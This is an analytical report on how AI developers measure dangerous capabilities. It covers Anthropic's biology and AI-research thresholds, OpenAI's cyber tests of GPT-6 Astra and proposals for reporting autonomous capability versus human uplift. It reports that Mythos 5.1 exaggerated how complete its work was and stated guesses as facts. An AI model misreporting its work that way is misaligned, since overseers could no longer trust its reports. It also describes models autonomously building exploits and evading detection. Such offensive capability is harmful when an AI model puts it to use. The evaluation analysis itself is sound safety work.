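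Expert red teaming and the tabletop exercise with biologists provide most of the support. Anthropic considers several weaknesses described earlier to be disqualifying, including the lack of new ideas and the misreported findings. It also found that Mythos 5.1 underestimated how errors build up over a long project and wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

The lack of new ideas is the most relevant of these to CB-2, because a team would recruit a world-leading specialist partly for ideas its own members lack. The errors are a weaker reason to rule the threshold out. Anthropic stresses that catching them takes considerable expertise, but a well-resourced team would probably have biologists who could catch many of them. The errors would hold back such a team mainly if only the missing specialist could spot them. They are a greater obstacle to the novices whom CB-1 concerns.

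The tabletop exercise came closest to the situation in CB-2. It had flaws, but the similar grades for generalists and specialists are evidence that the model can substitute for a specialist. A closer test would compare teams that have the model but no leading specialist with teams that have the specialist but no model. If the teams with the model did clearly worse over a long project, Anthropic would have direct evidence that the model could not replace the specialist.

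Without that comparison, the mismatch for Mythos 5.1 is more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it. Short exercises may miss what a team could achieve over months, and testing a helpful-only version may have made the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2, but it still applies stricter limits on dual-use biology research to both than to weaker models, which reduces the consequences if that judgment is wrong.

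## Cyber and AI research thresholds

Unlike most of the biological thresholds, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber concerns what a model does alone, and a model can meet it in either of two ways:

- Exploit condition: the model finds zero-days, which are flaws that a product's makers don't know about, in many hardened real-world critical systems. It develops working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, "without human intervention".
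- Attack condition: the model devises and carries out novel cyberattacks on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

An exploit is only part of an attack. An attacker with a working browser exploit must still get a victim to open a malicious page, move from that computer to something valuable and avoid detection. An attack can also succeed through stolen passwords, without a newly discovered flaw. A model could therefore meet either condition without meeting the other.

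OpenAI set out both conditions on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, when it could not yet rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. In September, it found that Astra can work without a person guiding each step. That wording is looser than the exploit condition, which requires the model to work without human intervention. A model whose operator stepped in once every ten hours would fit the September wording but would not meet the exploit condition.

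### What people contributed to the tests of Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes several kinds of evidence, with different amounts of human involvement.

| Evidence | What people supplied at the start | What people did during the work |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws, each with source code, a short description, the patch that fixed it and standard tools | OpenAI reports no help |
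| ExploitBench with newer flaws | 20 serious flaws, disclosed after Astra's training data ended | OpenAI reports no help |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code and isolated copies of 22 targets | OpenAI reports no help |
| Browser test | The target, a goal, source code, runnable versions and common research tools | Supervised for safety and validation, then asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release |
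| Operating-system test | The same kinds of material | Supervised for safety and validation |
| Tests by Irregular, an outside security lab | Challenges in isolated environments without public internet | OpenAI does not say |

On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software, all of them in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running code of its choice, so a perfect score doesn't mean every attempt succeeded.

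ExploitBench describes each flaw and supplies the patch, so it can't show that a model finds flaws by itself. OpenAI also suspects that some of the material was in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead.

The newer flaws reduce this problem. Astra succeeded on them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. These discoveries are better evidence for the exploit condition than the perfect score, because no description or patch existed for those flaws.

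Sandbox Bench tests discovery more directly, since all but one of its flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. But the targets are single components, such as file readers, modelled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI surrounds the real components with further protection, so succeeding on a target is not the same as breaking into a hardened system.

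The browser and operating-system tests come closest to the exploit condition. Both targets were hardened and widely used. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 subagents (copies that each work on part of the task). OpenAI barred its experts from giving Astra knowledge or ideas and from steering its research.

Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections and asked it to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, it found several previously unknown flaws and, within 12 hours, built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

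OpenAI writes that Astra received "minimal human interaction" beyond its first prompt, but the only interaction it describes from before the exploits were finished is the request to adapt the browser exploit. OpenAI doesn't say how often its experts stopped the model for safety reasons, or whether the model learned anything from their validation. An expert could have saved Astra hours of work by telling it that an exploit had failed, even without suggesting what to try next.

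OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system exploit also differ. The system card says Astra used one of the flaws it had found, while *Path to Astra* says it combined several. Either would be a serious result, but combining flaws takes more planning, so OpenAI should correct whichever account is wrong.

### Which condition the evidence supports

Astra's first 29 hours on the browser were autonomous if the undescribed interaction included no help. The exploit against the official release was not strictly autonomous, because a person noticed that the first result fell short and set a new goal. This contribution would be easy to remove, since OpenAI could have named the official release in the first prompt, and its experts gave Astra no ideas for getting past the added protections. Repeating the test with the official release named from the start would show whether Astra can produce the exploit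 autonomously.

A bigger uncertainty is whether two targets, plus those in outside tests, count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

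That doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's own tests, because the two groups may mean different things by "hardened", and Irregular's tests had no public internet access. Seven challenges are also too few to show that Astra can't do such work. If it had an independent 20% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about one time in five.

The attack condition has less support. The closest evidence is Irregular's test of long attack scenarios, in which Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and succeeded on 59% of attempts on average. OpenAI doesn't say whether those targets were hardened, whether Astra's strategies were new or how much its instructions revealed. In a separate set of short challenges, Astra evaded detection in 52% of attempts. The browser and operating-system tests don't show that Astra meets the condition either, since it received a chosen target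 and the target's source code and did not have to attack an organisation.

The evidence therefore suggests that Astra meets the exploit condition for some hardened systems, but does not directly show that it does so for many systems and at all levels of severity. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical is still sensible. OpenAI regards its results as a lower bound on Astra's capabilities, and a model that breaks a released browser in under two days warrants strong safeguards whichever condition it meets.

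The same tests reveal little about human-assisted capability. OpenAI notes that in most current work of this kind, a human researcher directs the agent, shares ideas and steers it away from dead ends. Its experts deliberately withheld this help, which a skilled attacker could provide.

Anthropic uses different categories. In its Tier 1, a model gives meaningful help with known techniques, but large operations still depend on people. In Tier 2, a model conducts operations completely autonomously and develops new offensive capabilities. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but wrote that the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

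A model that found zero-days on its own but needed a person to run the rest of the operation could be Critical under OpenAI's policy and Tier 1 under Anthropic's. Readers therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also kept the newer Mythos 5.2 in Tier 1, and Mowshowitz asks what results would have persuaded it to choose Tier 2. Without a published answer, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to Tier 2.

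### Replacing researchers and accelerating a laboratory

Anthropic's threshold for AI research also has two alternative conditions, but they concern different quantities. A model meets the substitution condition if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This condition tests autonomous capability, because no researcher would be left to help.

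The acceleration condition is met if the pace of AI progress increases dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of that pace that it can attribute to AI. This is human uplift measured across the whole laboratory, with its staff and models working together.

A laboratory could meet either condition without the other. Suppose that at two invented laboratories, a research project used to take 100 days:

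| Work | Laboratory A, before | Laboratory A, with AI | Laboratory B, before | Laboratory B, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to try | 10 days | 10 days (people) | 10 days | 1 day (model) |
| Writing code and analysing results | 70 days | 14 days (people and model) | 20 days | 2 days (model) |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 20 days | 20 days | 70 days | 70 days |
| Total | 100 days | 44 days | 100 days | 73 days |
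| Change in pace | | 2.3 times | | 1.4 times |

Laboratory A has more than doubled its pace, but its researchers still have to decide what to try, so the model can't replace them. Laboratory B's model does all of the researchers' work, but the laboratory's pace has risen by only 37% because experiments take as long as before. Laboratory B meets the substitution condition if its model's costs are low enough, but it doesn't meet the acceleration condition.

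Either result could matter for safety. Laboratory A might produce dangerous models before its safeguards are ready, and people at laboratory B might no longer understand or check the work. A developer that tested only whether its model could replace staff would miss the risk at laboratory A.

### The decision on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition. To judge substitution, it relied most on its staff's use of the model. The model often stated guesses as facts even when they were easy to check, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims and repeated actions that were not working, and it sometimes destroyed its own work.

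Anthropic also ran CoBench, a test built from real problems its engineers had solved. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from before the engineers solved the problem, and has to find its cause. Another model grades the answer. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

Working alone on CoBench, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful to work with on this kind of task. Anthropic suggests that it scored lower because it ran shorter investigations for the same token budget.

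METR tested Mythos 5.1 for ten working days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It found the model particularly impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, where progress is easy to measure. The model was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments, which need more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks on its own, but that it probably did noticeably speed up researchers who used it.

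For the acceleration condition, Anthropic used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, above the old trend. Anthropic attributed this to a single jump with Mythos Preview, after which progress had continued at its earlier rate. Anthropic also used internal measures of research speed, many of which it withheld from the public, and these did not show a sustained doubling.

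The evidence against acceleration was weaker than the evidence against substitution. Anthropic acknowledged that its measures lag and would have difficulty detecting very recent acceleration. The index also measures the models a laboratory produces, so a faster research method may not affect it until the next model is ready.

Anthropic applied the same two tests to Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later and reached the same result. A system card for a released model is an awkward place to report the acceleration test, because that test depends on the whole laboratory, including its unreleased internal models, while the substitution test depends on only one model.

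### How the acceleration finding changed

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

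The 1.9-fold increase compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, so it isn't yet a measure of uplift. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though it considers that share very uncertain. If the share is right, AI contributed about 0.72 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. For AI alone to double the pace at the same 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace, which is within METR's range.

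Comparing current progress with past progress can also underestimate uplift. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress. Suppose research had become harder, so that Anthropic's pace would have fallen to 0.8 times the old rate without AI, but rose to 1.6 times the old rate with it. Anthropic would measure a 1.6-fold acceleration, even though its pace was twice what it would have been without AI.

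METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it could exaggerate real progress. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow. Because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the main points. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster.

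Anthropic published the Mythos 5.2 card four days after METR's report. The Mythos 5.2 card estimated an acceleration of 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and judged that the model did not meet the threshold. It also dropped the idea of a single jump, which had been part of Anthropic's argument for Mythos 5.1 about ten weeks earlier, in September, and concluded that a faster rate of progress now fitted the data better.

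Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can't rule out a doubling when 32 of its 100 recalculations gave a value of at least 2. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic produced such recalculations by leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks each time. This shows how much the answer depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not whether the benchmarks measure research progress well or whether AI caused the change. The 32 recalculations therefore don't imply a 32% chance that AI has doubled the pace.

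But he is right about the decision. Anthropic applies biological safeguards when a model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold, without waiting for certainty. If it treated AI research the same way, an estimate of 1.88 with an interval that includes 2 would be enough to justify precautions.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that this does not contradict the previous day's card, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects enough acceleration, and the company based its finding on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

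Including expectations is sensible when measurements lag, but it makes the September decision look incomplete. The reason Anthropic gave then was that it did not observe a sustained doubling, which left open whether it expected one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read METR's later findings as showing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed.

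None of this shows that the models can replace Anthropic's staff. METR learned that AI still contributed mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also thought that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate the research, but it was not certain. Anthropic appears closer to laboratory A than to laboratory B.

### What "leads" and "research intern" measure

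In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, so the figure describes human-assisted capability with a large contribution from the model. The percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's models, which may overstate Claude's role.

The share of work that a model leads also does not measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose that people's time is the only limit on progress, that the 26% is a share of that time, and that Claude frees people from all of that 26%. The work would then take 74% as long, making the laboratory 1.35 times as fast. Supervising Claude would reduce the gain, but Claude's help with the other 74% could increase it enough to double the laboratory's pace.

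The rise in Claude's share of the work since February is more informative than the current level, as long as Anthropic kept its rating method and mix of work the same. If staff gave Claude many small jobs that nobody had bothered with before, its share could grow quickly even if Claude were no closer to replacing a researcher.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", its term for a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security.

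OpenAI estimated a success rate of 35% for tasks of that length. If both figures cover the same tasks, the 35% is a human-assisted result, and the agents completed fewer than 18 in 100 tasks without intervention. However, a count of interventions doesn't show how much they mattered. One person might have restarted a stalled process while another supplied the idea that solved the problem, and only the second contribution would be hard to replace with software.

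OpenAI uses another set of tests for its safety decision. The April 2025 version of its framework defines the High threshold for AI self-improvement as an effect like giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That threshold describes uplift, but in the Astra card's tests the model works alone on tasks such as debugging experiments, improving small training runs and entering data-science competitions.

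Astra scored 78% on 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. This was below the score OpenAI set for High capability, and the company judged that Astra did not reach that threshold. But researchers could still gain a lot from an assistant that solves most of their bugs. A direct test of this benefit would compare how quickly teams finish similar projects with and without it.

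### Felt and measured speed

Developers have often surveyed their staff instead. For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card in November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest Claude Code users, how much the model had increased their productivity. The median reported gain was 100%, or a doubling, and the mean was 220%, so a few people must have reported very large gains.

At the time, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. None of the 18 employees surveyed thought that Opus 4.5 met it, though two considered it close to a replacement, with significant limitations. The survey asked about both autonomous capability and uplift. Employees can judge autonomous capability by looking for work that the model fails to do, but uplift is harder to judge without a baseline.

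The uplift figures are less reliable because the survey sampled the heaviest users. People who gain most from a tool tend to use it most, so their answers probably overstate the gain to the average employee. The respondents also work for the company that sells the model. The survey is still useful as a source of examples, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a laboratory has crossed a numerical limit.

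The gap between individual and company-wide estimates was larger for Claude Mythos Preview. In a later survey, technical staff reported being about four times as productive as they would have been without AI, while Anthropic estimated the company's overall acceleration at less than 2x. METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains. By October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

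The 12 and the 1.9 could still both be right, since they measure different things. If AI made 52% of a project's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go 1.9 times as fast. The baselines also differ, because staff compared working with AI to working without it, while METR compared the company with a period when it already used some AI.

A controlled trial shows that people can misjudge how AI affects even their own work. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it.

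The trial doesn't show that AI slows down Anthropic's researchers in late 2026, because the tools are now much better, the work is different, and the trial's developers had years of experience with their own code, which left the models less to contribute. But those developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so a survey still can't establish that a model speeds up work, or by how much.

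Scepticism based on such results can also go too far. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised the biological evidence in the Opus 4.5 card, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that, although the bottom of its range equals the top of his, at 1.3.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

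METR did not trust these estimates, because many developers now held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial would have understated the gain. Paying developers more to work without AI might persuade some of them to submit such tasks. Another option is to assign the tasks, though developers would then often work on code they know less well.

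## Reporting the three quantities separately

OpenAI could have stated in a sentence how often its experts stepped in during GPT-6 Astra's browser test, but Anthropic would have needed another experiment to show how its biologists would have done without Mythos 5.1. If developers published the same basic facts about every result, and wrote "not measured" where they had no data, readers could quickly see what a report had left out and what had never been measured.

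### A minimum record

A developer that offers a result as evidence about a threshold should publish at least the items in the table below. The last column shows these items for an invented test in which security professionals used a model called Model Q to attack a simulated company network. In this example, the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model significantly helps people without security training take over a small company's network.

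| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Which of the three quantities, and for which people | Human-assisted capability of security professionals |
| Operators | Number, skill in the field and skill in using models | 12 professionals with at least five years' experience and 20 hours' practice with Model Q |
| Human interventions | Number and kind, after the first instruction | 84: 40 corrections of mistakes, 32 choices about what to try next, 12 restarts of crashed tools |
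| Hours | The limit and the time people spent | Limit of 8 hours, average of 5.5 |
| Attempts and selection | Number of attempts, and any that testers discarded or picked out | One attempt each, all 12 counted |
| Scaffold | Tools and token budget | Command line, standard security tools, 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Model version and safeguards | Differences from the released model, active safeguards, refusals | Helpful-only version of the released model, filters off, no refusals |
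| Baseline | Who worked without the model, and with what resources | None |
| Result and uncertainty | The score, its interval and the main limits of the test | 9 of 12 succeeded (75%, 95% interval 47% to 91%), on one network without defenders |
| Link to the threshold | The threshold's wording, and each inference from the result to it | The threshold concerns untrained people, and the result does not show how they would do |

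This record takes little extra work to fill in, since testers already know most of the answers and software can log every message a person sends to the model. The same items work for all three quantities. For autonomous capability, the operator is whoever wrote the instruction, and the number of interventions has to be zero. For human uplift, the developer has to describe both groups and explain how it assigned people to them.

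The professionals intervened seven times per attempt on average, and 72 of the 84 interventions were corrections or choices that drew on their training. If the log also showed that their only interventions in two of the nine successful attempts were restarting tools, that would be a good reason to test novices, although professionals wrote the instructions for those two attempts too.

Developers should report results both with and without safeguards where they can, because removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them.

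Linking the results to the threshold needs the most thought. The developer should quote the threshold, name the quantity it concerns and justify each step from the measured result to that quantity. It should also state which result would have changed its conclusion, and whether it decided this before the test.

Gupta and colleagues offer a useful model for this part of the record. They matched phrases in several companies' safety policies to separate criteria, such as who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan must cover and how large an improvement must be to count as material. A reader who disagrees with their conclusion can therefore see which criterion they dispute.

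One of their criteria still mixes two quantities. It concerns whether the model gives expert-level instruction, but the graders rated plans that people had written with the model. The ratings therefore also depended on the writers' skill, and could overstate or understate the quality of the model's instruction.

Gupta and colleagues count uplift as established only if a model meets all four of their capability criteria. If 80% of dangerous models met each criterion, independently of the others, only 41% would meet all four. They publish the result for each criterion, so readers can apply a less demanding rule.

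### One sentence, three claims

Suppose the developer also ran Model Q alone 20 times on the same network, and it succeeded four times. The developer then summarises all of its tests in one sentence: "Model Q enables expert-level attacks on company networks." This could refer to the model's autonomous capability, its human-assisted capability or the uplift it gives people.

| Precise claim | Quantity | Do the data support it? |
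|---|---|---|
| After one instruction and with no further help, Model Q took over the simulated network in 4 of 20 attempts (20%, interval 8% to 42%). | Autonomous capability | Yes, for this network |
| Security professionals using Model Q took over the simulated network in 9 of 12 attempts, within eight hours each (75%, interval 47% to 91%). | Human-assisted capability | Yes, for this network and people with similar skills |
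| People without security training take over such a network more often with Model Q than with internet access only. | Human uplift | No, because no untrained people took part |

The threshold concerns the third claim, the only one without support. The data do not establish expert uplift either, since the professionals might have succeeded 75% of the time without Model Q. The gap between 75% and 20% suggests only that the professionals contributed a great deal.

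The developer could still apply the stronger safeguards, as long as it reported that it had not measured novice uplift and was acting as a precaution because the model sometimes succeeds without human help.

To support the third claim, the developer would need a trial with novices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for reporting the result. The template covers the people, the task, the kind of access to AI, the outcome, the effect size with its interval, the comparison and the period, and includes a statement that applying the result more widely needs further evidence. For Model Q, the claim might be that eight hours of access raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points compared with internet access only, with an interval of 5 to 25 points.

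### What published guidance covers

Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to recommending that developers report all three quantities. They want system cards to include scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for both together, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. However, their recommendation for system cards doesn't include separate scores for novices and experts, and a pooled score can hide a serious effect. The invented Model Y discussed earlier raised novices' success rate from 5% to 30% and experts' from 60% to 65%. With equal numbers of novices and experts, the pooled rate would rise from 32.5% to 47.5%, and the developer would report an uplift ratio of about 1.5, although the ratio for novices is 6.

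*Principles and Guidelines* accounts more carefully for differences between people. Its 33 guidelines call for researchers to measure participants' skill in the field and their experience with AI separately before assigning them to groups, and to track how much each person uses the model. The paper also notes that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the humans used for comparison can use AI themselves.

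None of the 33 guidelines requires a test of the model alone, so a study could follow them all and still leave readers unable to tell whether novices did more than pass on the model's answers. The reporting template also fits only claims about the effect of access to AI, so it has no place for the first two claims about Model Q, though both are legitimate. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves studies.

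*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers automated chemical and biological tests, which mostly measure the model alone. A report can meet each of its 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. The criteria include most of the items in the minimum record, as well as disagreements among staff and predictions of how the model will improve after release. A report has to meet all 28 in full to give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. According to Gupta and colleagues, no single model report has satisfied the criteria.

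A report could meet every criterion in the standard and still use the score a model gets on its own as evidence of novice uplift. The standard requires only a brief reason why a test suits the threat, and it treats a comparison with human experts as an indicator of whether uplift is possible. It comes with a warning that its criteria are not sufficient for uplift trials or red teaming, and it offers only preliminary advice on those.

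One of the standard's sample answers shows how combining the quantities can obscure a large uplift. In it, a fictional developer raises a model's risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is that novices gain at least 30 percentage points, and another is that the model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks. A model that raised novices' success rate by 80 points but met only one other condition would stay at the lower level. If the threshold concerns novice uplift, a result that large should be enough by itself to raise the risk level.

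*STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that dangerous-capability tests are also a key component of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. But committing to run such tests does not by itself determine which of the three quantities a company measures.

In his guide for CSIS, Musheno recommends that evaluations measure, among other things, the human interventions and physical constraints that remain. He also recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Nobody could run a randomised trial on states, but a developer following this list would at least have to disclose when it was drawing conclusions about states from tests on novices.

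### Small numbers

A trial with too few people can easily miss a real effect, so a developer might argue that a weak measurement of uplift is no better than none. The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect that matters. If 5% of novices succeed without a model, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, by the standard formula and at the usual 5% significance level. The trials by Hong and colleagues and by RAND were about this size in total. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 720 people in each group.

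A trial of ordinary size can show whether novices make very large gains, but it can't rule out a modest gain. The developer should report the interval around the estimated gain so that readers can see which effects the trial ruled out.

Published advice conflicts on how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims, because early false findings could set bad precedents in a young field. For the fivefold rise, this would increase each group from about 80 people to about 120. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% level, which makes more sense for decisions about safeguards, where a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. The stricter level suits a scientific claim that others will build on. If a developer publishes the exact p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect), readers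 can apply either standard.

Small studies can be useful without a precise estimate. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* was too small to give statistically significant results, but its researchers identified several points in people's use of AI where controls might limit misuse without blocking beneficial work. Researchers can also combine small trials later, as long as each report gives the number of people, the average score and the spread of scores for every group.

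### Slow trials and predicted uplift

Developers release new models faster than researchers can run trials. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a full trial for every new version could halt testing. But a developer can complete most of the minimum record on the day of release, mark uplift as not measured, and run a trial later to inform its next decision. Until the trial is finished, it can apply safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic does for its CB-1 threshold.

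Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed substitute is the regression described earlier, which predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores. The data for it barely exist. Their review of public studies, from January 2026, has nine entries, of which only five include an uplift figure. Because two of the five compared several models, there are nine values of U in all, spread over four kinds of task:

- Drafting plans to acquire biological weapons: four values, from 1.5 to 2.5
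- Planning the reconstruction of a virus: three values, from 1.32 to 1.97
- Planning biological attacks: one value, 0.94
- Research tasks related to biological threats: one value, 1.15

Even these values are unreliable. The review lists an uplift of 2.1 from the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 1.5 for the same model from a later trial of the same kind of task. If both figures do describe that model, repeating the trial changed the estimate by 0.6, nearly as much as the 0.8 difference between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the later trial. It would be hard to separate differences between models from chance variation between trials with a regression on such data.

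Hong and colleagues, RAND, and Zhang and colleagues have since published larger trials, but all of them gave participants several models, so nobody can match the uplift they found to one model's benchmark scores.

A common rule of thumb is that a regression needs at least ten results for each weight it estimates. With five benchmarks, that means 50 values of U, all for the same task and kind of participant. At 160 people per trial, researchers would need 8,000 people. If they first combined the benchmarks into one index, they would need only ten values and 1,600 people. They could reduce this to 880 people by testing all ten models in one trial with a shared control group, but an unusually weak control group would then inflate all ten ratios.

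Benchmark scores also tend to rise together as models improve. If every model that does better on virology questions also does better at coding, we can't tell from the data which of the two helps novices. The predictions might still work for a while, then fail for the first model that is unusually good at only one. New frontier models tend to score higher than any model in the data, so predictions for them would rely on the trend continuing beyond the tested range.

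The equation also needs a constant term. As Vaccaro and colleagues write it, it predicts an uplift of zero for a model that scores zero on every benchmark, which would mean that people who used the model never succeeded. A useless model should have an uplift of about 1, because people would do as well with it as without it.

Even a good prediction would apply to a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether results on the safe task predict results on similar tasks. They suggest in the main text that the safe task should account for more than 25% of the variation, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for only about 6%. Neither standard would be high enough to justify a claim that a model is below a threshold.

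The regression could still help a developer decide which models to test first. The spot checks that Vaccaro and colleagues propose should include models picked at random from those with low predicted uplift. A developer that ran trials only after high predictions would never discover the dangerous models that the regression had missed. The developer should label any figure from the regression "predicted uplift" in the minimum record.

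### Details that could help attackers

Attackers would learn little about how to cause harm from most items in the minimum record, such as the number of participants, the hours they worked and the comparison group's score.

The kinds of human intervention are probably the riskiest item to publish. If a report named the exact step at which Model Q needs an expert, an attacker would know what kind of expert to recruit. But defenders and outside reviewers need the same information to judge who could use the model successfully. The developer can publish broad categories, as in the example above, and give the exact steps to an independent body.

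*STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a national AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. The developer can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Vaccaro and colleagues want the institutes to keep confidential registers where researchers would record their plans before collecting data and have their methods reviewed.

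An outside institute's statement is useful only if it is specific. If the institute just confirms that it has seen the details, readers still won't know whether the test had a comparison group or how often people helped the model. The institute should check each withheld item against the published record and state any disagreement. METR went further in its review of Anthropic's research pace, giving readers its own estimate, range and main doubts despite the redactions.
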